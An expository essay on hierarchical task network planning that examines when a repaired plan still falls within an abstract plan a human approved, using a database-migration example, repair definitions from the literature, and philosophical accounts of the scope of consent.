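# When a repaired plan still counts as the abstract plan a human approved

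## Abstract plans, their refinements and their repair

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program works out a course of action before anyone carries it out. In hierarchical planning, the program starts with a few broad steps and breaks each one into smaller steps until a machine can execute every step. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2014) traces the idea to a 1975 planner called NOAH. The best-known form of hierarchical planning today is hierarchical task network (HTN) planning. Roboticists use it to plan missions in advance and to adjust them along the way. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione, 2026) mentions experiments with it for NASA's Europa Lander.

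Hierarchical plans are appealing partly because people can follow them. The reasons for using a hierarchy given in *An Introduction to Hierarchical Task Network (HTN) Planning* (Bercher and Höller, 2018) include that a system can present a plan at different levels of abstraction and that users can take part in making it. A person can read and approve a handful of broad steps without reading the commands underneath. If something then fails halfway, the machine has to change the commands, and the changed plan may no longer be the one the person approved. Deciding whether it is requires exact definitions of a plan, a refinement and a repair.

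For example, the person in charge of moving a customer database from an old server to a new one might approve a plan with five tasks. BackUp secures the data, Copy puts it on the new server, Switch sends the customers' traffic there, and Retire takes the old server out of service. These four tasks run in that order. The fifth, Notify, warns the customers and can run at any time before Switch.

### States, actions and tasks

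The definitions here follow *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* (Geier and Bercher, 2011), whose compact formalism many later papers on HTN planning adopt.

A *state* is a set of facts. The facts in the set are true and all others are false. An *action* consists of three sets of facts: its preconditions, its add effects and its delete effects. A machine can execute action *a* in state *s* if *s* contains every precondition of *a*, and the result is the state

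*s′* = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

In words: strike out the deleted facts, then put in the added ones. (The lecture notes by Aiello and Georgievski (2024), *Introduction to AI Planning*, add first and delete afterwards. The two conventions differ only for an action that adds and deletes the same fact, and the database example has no such action.)

Before the move four facts hold. The data is on the old server (dataOnOld), customers are using that server (liveOnOld), it has power (oldServerOn), and the network rules permit large transfers between the two machines (bulkAllowed). The available actions are these:

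| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| snapshot | dataOnOld | snapshotTaken | – |
| verifySnapshot | snapshotTaken | snapshotVerified | – |
| openLink | oldServerOn | linkOpen | – |
| transfer | dataOnOld, linkOpen, bulkAllowed | dataOnNew | – |
| closeLink | linkOpen | – | linkOpen |
| upload | dataOnOld | dataAtFirm | – |
| download | dataAtFirm | dataOnNew | – |
| deleteUpload | dataAtFirm | – | dataAtFirm |
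| Notify | – | customersTold | – |
| Switch | dataOnNew, liveOnOld | liveOnNew | liveOnOld |
| wipe | dataOnOld | – | dataOnOld |
| powerOff | oldServerOn | – | oldServerOn |

Notify and Switch appear in the table because they are already actions. BackUp, Copy and Retire do not, because they are *abstract tasks*. In this formalism an abstract task has no preconditions or effects of its own, and no machine can execute it as it stands. (Much of the literature writes "compound task" for an abstract task and "primitive task" for an action.) Something has to replace it, and a *method* is a rule that gives one permitted replacement. The method library for the database move holds four:

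- BackUp becomes snapshot, then verifySnapshot.
- Copy becomes openLink, transfer, closeLink (method 1).
- Copy becomes upload, download, deleteUpload (method 2). The upload goes to an outside storage firm.
- Retire becomes wipe, then powerOff.

Some planners, the SHOP family among them, attach preconditions to methods as well. The methods above have none.

A *task network* is a set of tasks with constraints on their order. Formally, it is a triple (*T*, ≺, α), where *T* is a set of identifiers, ≺ is a partial order on them, and α gives each identifier the name of a task. The identifiers are needed so that a plan can contain the same task twice. The approved abstract plan is a task network with five identifiers, in which BackUp comes before Copy, Copy before Switch, Switch before Retire, and Notify before Switch.

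To apply a method, the planner removes the abstract task from the network and inserts a fresh copy of the method's smaller network in its place. Any task that had to precede the abstract task must now precede all of its replacements, and any task that had to follow it must follow them all. If the abstract task had no order relation to some other task, its replacements have none either. Notify and Copy are unordered, so after the replacement Notify may fall before openLink, after closeLink, or between openLink and transfer. The order constraints therefore permit customers to receive their notice while the copy is half done, which a reader of the approved plan might not have pictured.

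The *decomposition tree* records which method the planner applied to which abstract task. In the database example, the five approved tasks sit just below the root. Copy is labelled "method 1" or "method 2" and has three actions beneath it. The leaves of the tree are the actions of the finished plan. *HTN Plan Repair via Model Transformation* (Höller, Bercher and colleagues, 2020) calls the tree a "witness" that the plan refines the tasks it started from. A checker that has the tree doesn't need to search for a derivation, which can take a lot of computation.

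### Which plans count as solutions

A *linearisation* of a task network is a complete ordering of its tasks that respects the order constraints. Geier and Bercher accept a task network as a solution if it contains only actions, can be derived from the initial task by repeatedly applying methods, and has at least one linearisation that is executable from the initial state.

Other papers vary these conditions, and some of the variations matter for approval. Geier and Bercher start from a single initial task, whereas most later versions start from an initial task network. *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2015) shows that this makes no real difference, since one extra abstract task and one extra method convert a network into a single task. The approved abstract plan can therefore serve as the initial task network. The same paper notes that a stricter definition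 could require *all* linearisations to be executable, as some related formalisms do. Under the weaker condition that at least one is executable, a plan may pass although most of its permitted orderings would fail, so whoever executes it has to know which ordering to use. Höller and colleagues, and more recently Tang and Bercher (2026) in *Symmetries and Other Variations of “End-Recursive” HTN Problems*, also require the plan to end in a state that contains certain goal facts. The database plan has no separate goal beyond carrying out the five tasks.

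Deriving the plan from the initial tasks is what separates HTN planning from classical planning, where any executable sequence that reaches the goal will do. Consider this sequence:

snapshot, verifySnapshot, openLink, transfer, closeLink, wipe, Notify, Switch, powerOff.

Every action in this sequence has its preconditions satisfied, and the sequence ends in the same state as a proper execution of the plan, but it is not a solution. The action wipe belongs to Retire, which must follow Switch. Here wipe comes first, so for a while the customers are working on an empty server. No precondition in the table rules this out; only the order of the approved tasks does. *A Survey on Hierarchical Planning* (Bercher, Alford and Höller, 2019) notes that a modeller can put knowledge about how the world works into the hierarchy as well as into preconditions and effects. A check of preconditions and effects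 alone will miss the knowledge in the hierarchy.

A *refinement* of an abstract plan is any more detailed plan that results from applying methods and, where the definition allows, adding order constraints. Planners that search through task networks add such constraints to find an order in which the plan can run, according to the same survey. The *refinement space* is the set of all refinements under a given method library.

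### The twelve refinements of the database plan

In the database move, BackUp and Retire have one method each and Copy has two, so decomposition yields two networks of actions. In both, five actions come before Switch in a fixed order: snapshot, verifySnapshot and the three actions of the chosen copying method. After Switch come wipe and powerOff, also in a fixed order. Only Notify can move, and it has six possible positions: before the first of the five actions, in any of the four gaps between them, or right after the last. With two networks and six positions in each, the refinement space contains 12 action sequences.

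All 12 sequences are executable from the initial state, so it makes no difference here whether we require one linearisation to be executable or all of them. If we count networks instead of sequences, the plan has two fully detailed refinements with six linearisations each. The count of 12 is more useful because a machine that performs one action at a time must pick a sequence.

Few real refinement spaces are this small. *A Survey on Hierarchical Planning* uses the example of wiring a home entertainment system, in which a task connects a source device to a sink device. One method plugs the source directly into the sink. The other goes through an intermediate device, which creates further connecting tasks. When a method can reintroduce the kind of task it replaces, decomposition can continue indefinitely. The refinement space can then be infinite, so nobody could approve a plan by reading through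 all its refinements.

This is also why a plan approved at a high level leaves choices to the machine. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Brand, Ganian and colleagues, 2024) treats the separation of what the user wants done from how the machine does it as the model's crucial feature. In the paper's example, a person going to work must leave the house before travelling, but may take the stairs or the lift. For the database, somebody or something has to choose between the two copying methods and decide where to put Notify, and neither choice appears among the five approved tasks.

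The choices can matter even though all 12 sequences end in the same state, as far as the listed facts go. In six of them, the customer data is on another company's machines for some time. Whether the approver accepted that by accepting Copy depends on what the approval covers. The formalism doesn't specify this, only which plans the methods can generate from the approved tasks.

### Repair and replanning

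During execution, the actual state can differ from the state the model predicted because an action has an unexpected result or because somebody else changes the world. Höller and colleagues describe such a failure by listing the original planning problem, the plan with its decomposition tree, the actions already executed, the set *F*⁺ of facts that are unexpectedly true, and the set *F*⁻ of facts that are unexpectedly false. Not every deviation matters, since the remaining actions may still be executable.

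When it does matter, Höller and colleagues distinguish two responses. In *replanning*, the system discards the old plan and generates a new one from the current state. In *repair*, it modifies the unexecuted part of the plan to cope with the unexpected state.

In classical planning, the choice between repair and replanning is mostly practical, because any executable route from the current state to the goal is acceptable. A 2006 experiment by Maria Fox and colleagues showed that repair could produce new plans faster than replanning from scratch, and with fewer changes. They called the new plan's similarity to the old one its *stability*. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) takes this experiment as its starting point.

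It is less clear what replanning would mean for a task network. If the machine starts again with all five approved tasks, it takes a second snapshot. If it starts with only the remaining tasks, someone must first decide what remains of a partly finished Copy. Höller and colleagues reject plain replanning for HTN plans altogether, arguing that a hierarchy can require certain actions to occur together and that replanning from scratch leaves out those that have already run. How far those actions constrain the rest of the plan is a separate question.

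The word "repair" can also permit different sets of changes. Zaidins and colleagues compared three recent repair algorithms and proved that they correspond to three different definitions of the problem, each with its own set of solutions. One of them, IPyHOPPER, goes back to the task whose decomposition produced the failed action and looks for another decomposition from the current state. If every alternative there fails, it moves one level up the tree and tries again. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) applies the same procedure to travel itineraries after a disruption, but cautions that reusing the old structure this way does not guarantee the fewest edits.

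Stability and refinement measure different things, and this matters more for approval. Suppose none of the database actions has run yet. Using method 2 instead of method 1 replaces three of the nine actions, and the result is still one of the 12 refinements. Putting wipe ahead of Switch moves only one action, but the result is not one of the 12. So the size of a change doesn't determine whether the abstract tasks allow the new plan.

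### The failure

Suppose the machine chooses method 1 and puts Notify directly before Switch:

snapshot, verifySnapshot, openLink, transfer, closeLink, Notify, Switch, wipe, powerOff.

The first three actions run as predicted. Then a network administrator tightens the rules and blocks large transfers between the two servers. In the notation of Höller and colleagues, *F*⁻ contains bulkAllowed and *F*⁺ is empty. The link is open, but transfer cannot run because one of its preconditions no longer holds.

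The executed prefix is snapshot, verifySnapshot, openLink. Of the six remaining actions, closeLink and Notify could go ahead, but Switch could not, because it needs the data on the new server and transfer would have put it there. The customers are still using the old machine, which holds the live data, and have not yet been told about a move.

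## What the approval of an abstract plan covers

The machine can no longer use transfer, but method 2 gives it another way to copy the data. To keep the case simple, suppose the administrator changed the network rules one action earlier, before the machine opened the link. Only snapshot and verifySnapshot have run, and the repaired plan would be:

snapshot, verifySnapshot, upload, download, deleteUpload, Notify, Switch, wipe, powerOff.

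This is one of the 12 refinements of the five approved tasks, and one of the six that send the customer data to an outside storage firm.

### Three readings of an approval

On the *step reading*, the approver accepted the listed steps by name, in the order shown. The repaired plan still has a Copy step between BackUp and Switch, so the approval covers it. But a name rules out very little. Shivashankar, Kuter and Nau (2011), in *Hierarchical Goal Network Planning*, note that tasks in the standard HTN formalism are syntactic terms, and that a task's meaning depends on which methods apply to it and what they do. Without the methods, "Copy" is a label, and a machine could put any actions beneath it without changing the plan the approver saw.

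On the *refinement reading*, the approver accepted every plan in the refinement space of the method library as it stood at the time. This gives the names in the abstract plan a definite meaning. The approval covers the switch to method 2 because the library already contained that method. Adding methods to the library later does not widen the approval.

On the *results reading*, the approver accepted a promise about what the plan will and won't bring about. We can write such a promise as three lists: facts *R* that must hold at the end, facts *F* that must never hold along the way, and pairs *O* of conditions that must come about in a certain order. A plan that passes through the states *s*₀, …, *s*ₙ keeps the promise if

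- *R* ⊆ *s*ₙ,
- *F* ∩ *s*ᵢ = ∅ for every *i*, and
- for each pair (*p*, *q*) in *O*, whenever *q* holds in some state, *p* held in an earlier one.

For the database move, a cautious approver might settle on these lists:

- *R* = {snapshotVerified, customersTold, dataOnNew, liveOnNew}
- *F* = {dataAtFirm}
- *O* = {(snapshotVerified, dataOnNew), (customersTold, liveOnNew), (liveOnNew, not dataOnOld)}

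The last pair excludes wiping the old server while customers still depend on it. Under these lists, the approval does not cover the switch to method 2, because upload makes dataAtFirm true. If we remove dataAtFirm from *F*, the approval covers the switch. The approver accepted five names and wrote no lists, so somebody else has to reconstruct the lists, and the result depends on whether that person thinks of storage firms.

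The readings can also disagree the other way round. Suppose nobody has blocked the transfer and the machine wants to open the link before it takes the snapshot:

openLink, snapshot, verifySnapshot, transfer, closeLink, Notify, Switch, wipe, powerOff.

This plan satisfies everything in the three lists, but it is not a refinement, because openLink is part of Copy and the approved plan puts all of Copy after BackUp. The answer is unclear on the step reading, because "copy" may or may not include opening a link.

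A promise about results has to cover the path as well as the end state. Goldman (2009), in *A Semantics for HTN Methods*, repeats an old example about running around a track three times. If we describe that task only by its end state, it amounts to being in the same place and tired.

The refinement reading also has a weakness, because a plan can follow the methods faithfully and still fail to achieve what everybody wanted. Shivashankar and colleagues describe a goal with two parts and a task for each. If the method for the later task undoes the first part as a side effect, the plan performs both tasks but doesn't reach the goal. The SHOP planner had a similar problem at the 2000 International Planning Competition. Its methods for the card game Freecell contained an error, so it sometimes returned plans that did not solve the game, and the organisers disqualified it.

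Shivashankar and colleagues responded by attaching methods to goals instead of task names. In their formalism, a method is relevant to a goal if it makes some part of the goal true and no part false. An HTN planner considers a method for a task only if someone has tagged it for that task, regardless of what facts it would bring about. If a technician could carry the customer data across on a disk, dataOnNew would become true, so the results reading would allow it. The refinement reading would exclude it because neither method for Copy mentions a disk.

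### The approved level

A simpler rule needs neither lists of facts nor a method library. It uses the *approved level*, which consists of the steps the approver saw, at whatever depth of detail. In the database plan, these are the five approved tasks. The machine may settle details strictly below this level, but any change at or above it alters what the approver accepted. If the five tasks had themselves come from a method for a larger task, such as MoveDatabase, and the machine picked a different method for that task, that would be a change above the approved level.

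The switch from method 1 to method 2 counts as a detail under the rule because it happens beneath Copy. Yet sending customer data to another company may be the most consequential step in the plan. A step's depth in the tree reflects how far the modeller broke a task down, which is a poor guide to what the approver cares about.

The rule can also be too strict. Notify is a single action at the approved level, so if the mail server failed and the machine texted the customers instead, it would be replacing an approved step. If the modeller had written Notify as an abstract task, with one method for email and another for text messages, the same change would count as a detail.

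Moves between tasks cause a different problem. The action wipe is below the approved level, and moving it ahead of Switch keeps all five approved steps in the tree but breaks the approved order. The rule must therefore also require that everything below a step inherits that step's place in the order. If we add this requirement and restrict the machine to methods in the library, the rule is equivalent to the refinement reading, with the approved level as the initial task network.

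The approved level also depends on how much of the plan the display shows. An approver who clicks on Copy sees the underlying actions openLink, transfer and closeLink. A later switch to method 2 then changes steps on the approved level, so someone who clicked out of curiosity gets a more rigid plan than someone who didn't. A system that lets people expand steps would have to ask them separately which details they want to keep.

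### The case for staying in the refinement space

Behnke, Höller and colleagues (2016), in *Change the Plan*, study systems that show a user a plan, take a request to change it and return a new plan. A scientist might ask a Mars rover to photograph its surroundings before it samples the surface, for example. The new plan has to satisfy the request, but it is less obvious which of the original conditions it must still meet. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

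1. The changed plan must be executable.
2. If executability were enough, the methods would be a mere guide for the search, and the planner could ignore the knowledge in them whenever it changed a plan.
3. HTN problems ordinarily state no goal. They ask the planner to perform certain tasks, so the hierarchy is part of the problem. Without it, any executable sequence would be a solution.
4. Methods can encode conditions on a valid plan that preconditions and effects cannot express.
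5. A changed plan must therefore lie in the refinement space, and the system has to verify this after every change.

The database move shows why premise 3 is needed. If executability were enough, the empty plan would be acceptable. So would a plan consisting only of powerOff, which is executable from the initial state but switches off the server that the customers are using.

Premise 4 rests on two theoretical results. An algorithm can decide whether any classical problem has a solution, but no algorithm can do this for every HTN problem, so no general translation from HTN to classical planning exists. Earlier work by the same group showed that HTN problems can impose structures on their solutions that classical problems cannot. In an example by Höller and colleagues, a driver must pay one toll for every stretch of road used in a city centre, however many there are.

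Each premise is weaker in some cases. Some HTN problems state a goal. If the database problem had dataOnNew and liveOnNew as its goal, that would rule out the empty plan and the lone powerOff, but the machine could still skip the backup and the notice to customers. Premise 4 is only about what methods can encode, and a particular library may contain only what a modeller could have written as preconditions. For example, instead of requiring Retire to follow Switch, a modeller could have protected the customers by giving wipe the precondition liveOnNew.

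The conclusion is also only a minimum. Behnke and colleagues do not treat every refinement as equally welcome. They want a changed plan to stay close to the old one so that the user can follow it, and they would let the planner relax such limits only with a warning. Their definition also enlarges the space by accepting extra order constraints, because a user who asks for *a* before *b* would be baffled by a refusal when the plan permits either order.

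In their setting the user asks for the change, while in a repair the machine proposes it. The premises do not depend on who suggests the change. If anything, the limit matters more for repair, because the approver of the database move has agreed only to the original plan, while the scientist who asks for the photograph first has already agreed to that much of the new one.

Höller and colleagues also require a repaired plan to be a refinement of the original task network. They reject having the model's designer make every intermediate state a safe place to start planning afresh, because this is laborious and prone to error. They also reject having the program that calls the planner add any missing tasks, because this splits knowledge of the domain between two systems. However, of the three repair algorithms that Zaidins and colleagues compared, IPyHOPPER and SHOPFixer can both return a plan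 that the library could not have generated from the original tasks.

### Methods as facts, advice or orders

On the opposing view, methods only guide the search. According to *A Survey on Hierarchical Planning*, a common maxim in classical planning was to model "physics, not advice", which meant describing what is possible in the world and letting the planner find a route. Hierarchies were introduced to give planners advice again, and they made the search much faster. If methods are advice, a repair that ignores them may take longer to find but is no worse as a plan. Some formalisms are built on this view. They state the goal as a set of facts and let the planner insert any action, so the hierarchy does not constrain the solutions.

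But a hierarchy can also encode facts about the world. In the survey's home entertainment example, the tasks encode where the video signal goes, which is not recorded in the state. If a planner could insert actions freely, it could unplug a cable, and the state would not show that the television had lost its picture.

The database library contains both kinds of knowledge, search advice and facts about the world. Method 1 puts openLink before transfer, but transfer already has linkOpen as a precondition, so this ordering is advice that only reduces the planner's search. Retire puts wipe before powerOff, and a server that is switched off can't be wiped. Only the method records that fact, because the sole precondition of wipe is dataOnOld, which would allow the two actions in reverse order.

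The action deleteUpload fits neither description. No later action requires the upload to be gone, and it could stay with the storage firm. It is in the plan because somebody decided it should be. Goldman writes that HTN methods let designers stipulate actions "just because I say so". His examples are standard operating procedures, a medical treatment associated with good outcomes but for which nobody has a causal model, and a fuel reserve for contingencies outside the model. BackUp resembles the fuel reserve, since no action in the database move has snapshotVerified as a precondition. We might call such methods orders. A planner that works from preconditions, effects and a short goal will drop them as unnecessary, even though the approver may have been counting on them.

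The formalism does not mark whether a method is a fact, advice or an order. A checker that treats all methods as advice could pass a repair that leaves the customer data with the storage firm, while one that treats them all as binding will reject the harmless plan that opens the link before the snapshot. Rejecting a harmless plan means asking the approver a question, whereas an upload that nobody deletes may go unnoticed for years. This is a reason to treat methods as binding unless the modeller has marked them as advice.

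### What fixes the scope of consent

A plan can satisfy the modeller's rules without being something the approver agreed to. Philosophers have studied a similar problem in agreements between people. Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, defines the scope of someone's consent as the actions they permit by giving it. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, illustrates the problem by asking whether you may bring your partner, or your dog, if I let you stay in my summer house while I'm away. The comparison is fair even though approving a plan also tells the machine to act, because Dougherty counts requests and other directives as ways of giving consent.

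For the repair that switches to method 2, suppose the approver meant to allow any route when she accepted Copy, including the storage firm, which she had used before, but she only accepted five names on a screen. Suppose also that a machine-readable company policy requires a separate sign-off before customer data leaves the company's own computers.

On one account, an action is within the scope of consent if the person consenting intends to permit it, because controlling whether you consent matters little if you can't also control what you consent to. On this account, the approval covers the upload, though the machine has no way to determine that.

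Another account requires the other party to correctly interpret her behaviour as showing that intention. She conveyed nothing about storage firms by accepting the word "Copy", so on this account her approval does not cover the upload.

Dougherty rejects both accounts in favour of one based on evidence. According to Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, this account places an action within the scope of consent if three conditions are met. First, the person has given consent and not revoked it. Second, the available reliable evidence sufficiently supports the interpretation that she intends her consent to apply to the action. Third, the evidence that the other party would have after making any inquiries they ought to make also supports that interpretation. Evidence is reliable if both parties must reasonably accept that it bears on the interpretation.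 The company policy is reliable evidence, and it counts against reading her consent as covering the upload. The upload is therefore outside the approval, at least until the machine asks and she agrees.

In a different version of the case, the approver pictured a direct connection between the servers and would have refused anything else. But the approval page described both copying methods, no policy forbids the upload, and she has approved earlier moves that went through the same firm. On the intention and communication accounts, her approval does not cover the upload, because both require that she intends to permit it. On the evidence account, it probably does. Dougherty defends such verdicts with cases in which the person giving permission is mistaken. In Woodard's version, a host says "Please, bring your dog!" in the belief that the dog is a golden retriever, but it is a Labrador. The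 invitation covers the Labrador even if the host privately meant to exclude Labradors.

The evidence account helps show when the refinement reading is fair to the approver. To the planner, Copy means whatever the library allows. The approver is bound by that meaning only if she could reasonably be expected to accept the library as a guide to what she was approving. A page describing both methods would do much to justify that expectation, but a file that only the engineers read would not.

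Woodard objects that the account offers little practical guidance. People applying it have to weigh conventions, past dealings, personality and the stakes with no definition of what counts as reasonable, and the parties to a dispute will weigh them differently. This is a serious drawback for a machine that has to choose a repair halfway through a job, whereas the question of whether a plan is in the refinement space at least has a definite answer.

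Ichikawa objects with the example of a patient who agrees to a procedure in such faltering English that the doctor can't be sure the patient means to agree to a biopsy. On Dougherty's principle, the biopsy is outside the scope of the consent. If the doctor then learns enough about how the patient speaks to have sufficient evidence that the patient meant to agree to it, the biopsy falls within the scope, although the patient has done nothing more. Ichikawa finds this strange and would separate what the patient consented to from whether the doctor took enough care to find out. A doctor who goes ahead without checking is reckless even if the patient did consent.

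Under Ichikawa's distinction, a machine repairing a plan could stay inside the approved plan and still act wrongly by uploading the data without good reason to think it was allowed to. Dougherty would say the same machine had left the approved plan. Either way, the machine should ask before uploading anything, and the approver's answer determines whether dataAtFirm belongs on the list of forbidden facts.

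## Repairs that begin after some steps have been executed

In the failure as first described, the administrator blocked large transfers after the machine had opened the link between the servers. The executed prefix is therefore snapshot, verifySnapshot, openLink. If the machine now switches to method 2, the complete record of the job will be:

snapshot, verifySnapshot, openLink, upload, download, deleteUpload, Notify, Switch, wipe, powerOff.

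The seven actions after openLink can all run, and on their own they look correct, because they copy the data, warn the customers, switch the traffic and retire the old server in the approved order. But none of the 12 refinements of the approved plan contains both openLink and upload. This plan also never closes the link, because only method 1 contains closeLink, whereas all 12 refinements end with no link open.

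### Why the remaining steps are not enough

In the database move, the fact linkOpen at least shows that something is unfinished. Höller and colleagues give an example in which no fact does. A driver crosses a city that charges a toll for every stretch of road beginning in the centre, and pays on the way out, once per stretch. The abstract task move(*a*, *c*) means getting from *a* to *c*, and two of its methods do most of the work:

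- Outside the centre, move(*a*, *c*) becomes drive(*a*, *b*), then move(*b*, *c*).
- Inside the centre, move(*a*, *c*) becomes driveTA(*a*, *b*), then move(*b*, *c*), then payToll.

The other methods end the recursion. Whenever the planner adds a stretch inside the centre, it also adds a payment, which waits until the rest of the journey is over. For a trip from A to H the planner might return:

drive(A, C), driveTA(C, G), driveTA(G, F), driveTA(F, H), payToll, payToll, payToll.

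At G the driver discovers that the road to F is closed. A planner that starts afresh from G returns:

driveTA(G, E), driveTA(E, F), driveTA(F, H), payToll, payToll, payToll.

This plan is correct on its own, with three stretches and three payments. But the driver had already used the road from C to G, so over the whole trip the driver covers four stretches and pays for only three.

Checking preconditions and effects doesn't reveal the missing payment. Checking the new plan against the methods doesn't either, because the plan is a correct refinement of move(G, H). A state contains only facts that are true or false, so to record the debt there, the modeller would have to fix a maximum number of stretches in advance or use a richer language with numbers. In the current model, the debt exists only in the old decomposition tree, where a payment for the stretch from C to G had not yet been executed.

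Starting afresh can also keep robots from finishing the job, which is a separate matter from staying within an approval. Bansod, Patra and colleagues (2022), in *HTN Replanning from the Middle*, simulated a team of flying and driving robots that search for disaster victims. After a failure, one version of the control program called the planner again with the same task and the new state. The other kept the decomposition tree and resumed planning from the point of failure. Of 961 solvable problems, the first version failed on 493 and the second on 29, even though the researchers had designed the methods mainly for the first. This suggests that methods written for a normal start often work badly from the middle of a task.

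### The strict definition

Höller and colleagues define a *repaired plan* by three conditions:

1. It is executable from the original initial state.
2. It is a refinement of the original task network.
3. It has a linearisation that begins with exactly the executed actions, in the order in which they ran. The actions after them work despite the unexpected change and lead to a goal state.

We can call this the strict definition. Condition 1 has to be read loosely, because a repair may rely on a fact that only the unexpected change made true, and without that change the repaired plan could not run from the initial state. The paper's repair procedure removes this problem by treating the change as an effect of the last executed action.

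The strict definition applies to the whole repaired plan, including the steps already executed. In the toll example, a repaired plan must contain driveTA(C, G), and every refinement that contains this step also contains a payment for it, so the driver pays four tolls.

No repaired plan exists for the database move. Three of the 12 refinements begin with snapshot, verifySnapshot, and openLink, and differ only in where Notify goes. All three contain transfer, which needs bulkAllowed, and no action in the table can make bulkAllowed true again. Under the strict definition, the machine has to stop and go back to the approver.

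The definition fixes the executed actions but not the methods that produced them. Suppose the library also had a method that opens the link, sends the data in small pieces and closes it. A planner could then count openLink as the first step of this method, even though the machine opened the link for a bulk transfer. This is consistent with the refinement reading, under which the approver accepted every method in the library.

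Bercher, Biundo and colleagues used the same idea earlier in an assistant that tells people how to connect a home theatre, described in *Plan, Repair, Execute, Explain*. If a cable turns out to be broken, the system plans again from the original task network. It adds "obligations" that force every completed step into the new plan in the order the user performed them because, they say, a refinement of the initial plan may need those steps. But their model contained no actions for unplugging a cable, so in some situations the assistant could find no repair. The database library has a similar gap, because it can close the link only after a transfer.

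### Turning a repair into an ordinary planning problem

A planner normally has no notion of a step that has already happened. Höller and colleagues therefore rewrite the planning problem so that an unmodified HTN planner can only return plans that begin with the executed prefix. If the machine has executed the actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₘ, the rewriting works as follows:

1. Add new facts *l*₀, …, *l*ₘ to mark positions in the prefix. Only *l*₀ is true at the start.
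2. For each executed action *a*ᵢ, create a copy *r*ᵢ that replays it. The copy keeps the original's preconditions and effects, but it also requires and deletes *l*ᵢ₋₁ and adds *l*ᵢ. The copies can therefore run only in the order of the prefix.
3. Build the unexpected change into the last copy:
   add(*r*ₘ) = (add(*a*ₘ) \ *F*⁻) ∪ *F*⁺ ∪ {*l*ₘ}
   del(*r*ₘ) = del(*a*ₘ) ∪ *F*⁻ ∪ {*l*ₘ₋₁}
4. Make *l*ₘ a precondition of every original action, so that nothing new can happen before the replay is complete.
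5. Add *l*ₘ to the goal, so that no plan can omit the replay.
6. Wherever a method calls for an action *a*, put a new abstract task there instead. One method turns this task into *a* itself. If *a* is in the prefix, a further method turns it into the copy.

For the database move, steps 2 and 3 produce three copies:

| Copy | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| replaySnapshot | dataOnOld, *l*₀ | snapshotTaken, *l*₁ | *l*₀ |
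| replayVerify | snapshotTaken, *l*₁ | snapshotVerified, *l*₂ | *l*₁ |
| replayOpenLink | oldServerOn, *l*₂ | linkOpen, *l*₃ | *l*₂, bulkAllowed |

At the start only replaySnapshot can run, because every other action needs a position fact that is still false. The other two copies must follow it. Step 6 then connects the executed steps to the rest of the plan. The planner may put replayOpenLink only where a method calls for openLink. Only method 1 does, so transfer and closeLink have to come later. But replayOpenLink has deleted bulkAllowed, so transfer can't run. The planner tries every possibility and reports that the problem has no solution.

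In the toll example, the same construction makes the planner put the stretch from C to G back into the tree along with its payment. The driver carries out the resulting plan starting from its third action.

Each executed action adds one position fact, one copy of itself, at most one abstract task and at most two methods. The rewritten problem is therefore at most quadratic in the combined size of the original problem and the executed prefix. The rewriting adds no recursion to a library that has none and keeps a totally ordered library totally ordered, so a planner that relies on either property can still solve the rewritten problem. However, no algorithm can determine for every HTN problem whether a repair exists.

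The construction comes from research on plan recognition, in which a program observes someone's first few actions and infers their task. In *Hierarchical Plan Repair via Plan Recognition and Plan Correction*, Pantůčková and Barták (2025) build further on this connection by repairing a plan through a recognition problem and a correction problem. They change only the unexecuted part of the plan and respect the task hierarchy.

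Some formalisms let the planner insert actions that no method calls for. Höller and colleagues point out that, even then, a repair can't always treat the executed prefix as a series of insertions and plan the original tasks afresh. This fails if the hierarchy requires an action that can happen only once and has already happened, because the planner would have to include it a second time and would find no executable plan.

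### Letting a failed task start again

SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER use a looser rule, which Goldman, Zaidins and colleagues explain in *A Comparative Analysis of Plan Repair in HTN Planning*. These algorithms may redo any method from its beginning if its preconditions hold at that moment. The executed actions stay in the record but need not fit into the new decomposition.

Zaidins and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task T that one method turns into *a*, *b*, *c*. The machine executes *a* and *b*, and then *c* becomes impossible. If another method turns T into *a*′, *b*′, *c*′, SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER will try it, and the whole record becomes *a*, *b*, *a*′, *b*′, *c*′. The strict definition rejects this sequence because no method generates it from T.

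Their formal definition of a loose repair does not cover this example. For a partly executed task, it allows replanning only of the subtasks that have not started, so T could not begin again with *a*′. The pseudocode and worked examples do restart the whole task, and they are the better guide to how the programs behave.

The two programs find the task to restart in different ways. According to Goldman, Kuter and Freedman, in *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, SHOPFixer records a *causal link* for every precondition while it plans, noting the action that made a fact true and the task that needs it. After a disturbance, it looks up the first task that has lost a fact it needs and replans from that task's parent in the tree. IPyHOPPER keeps no such record and instead simulates the remaining actions until one fails. In *Implicit Dependency Detection for HTN Plan Repair*, Zaidins,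 Roberts and Nau chose simulation because the actions and methods in their planner are ordinary Python functions, which don't list their preconditions and effects in a form a program could trace.

The strict definition seems to rule out some sensible repairs. Goldman, Zaidins and colleagues imagine a traveller who can reach another city by rail or by air. The traveller takes the bus to the railway station and finds it closed. The obvious repair is to take a bus to the airport and fly, but no method for the trip contains both bus rides, so the strict definition rejects it.

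A similar case comes from a standard planning benchmark. A satellite switches on an instrument, turns towards a ground station, calibrates the instrument and turns towards the phenomenon it is to photograph. Then the instrument loses its calibration. In this library, calibration occurs only as preparation for an observation, so no refinement contains two calibrations without an observation between them, and a strict repair is impossible. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER treat the preparation as failed and calibrate again. Someone who had approved "take an image of this phenomenon" would be surprised to learn that the second calibration went beyond the plan.

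In the database move, the same rule lets the machine restart Copy with method 2. This produces the plan from the beginning of this section, which ends with the link still open.

The loose rule does not lose a payment in the toll example. The failed action, driveTA(G, F), belongs to move(G, H). This task has not started when the road closes, so the program can replace its whole decomposition, and the new one contains three stretches and three payments. The fourth payment, for the stretch from C to G, belongs to the surrounding task move(C, H). The program leaves that task in place, so the payment stays in the plan. The fresh plan from G was wrong because the planner had discarded the entire tree.

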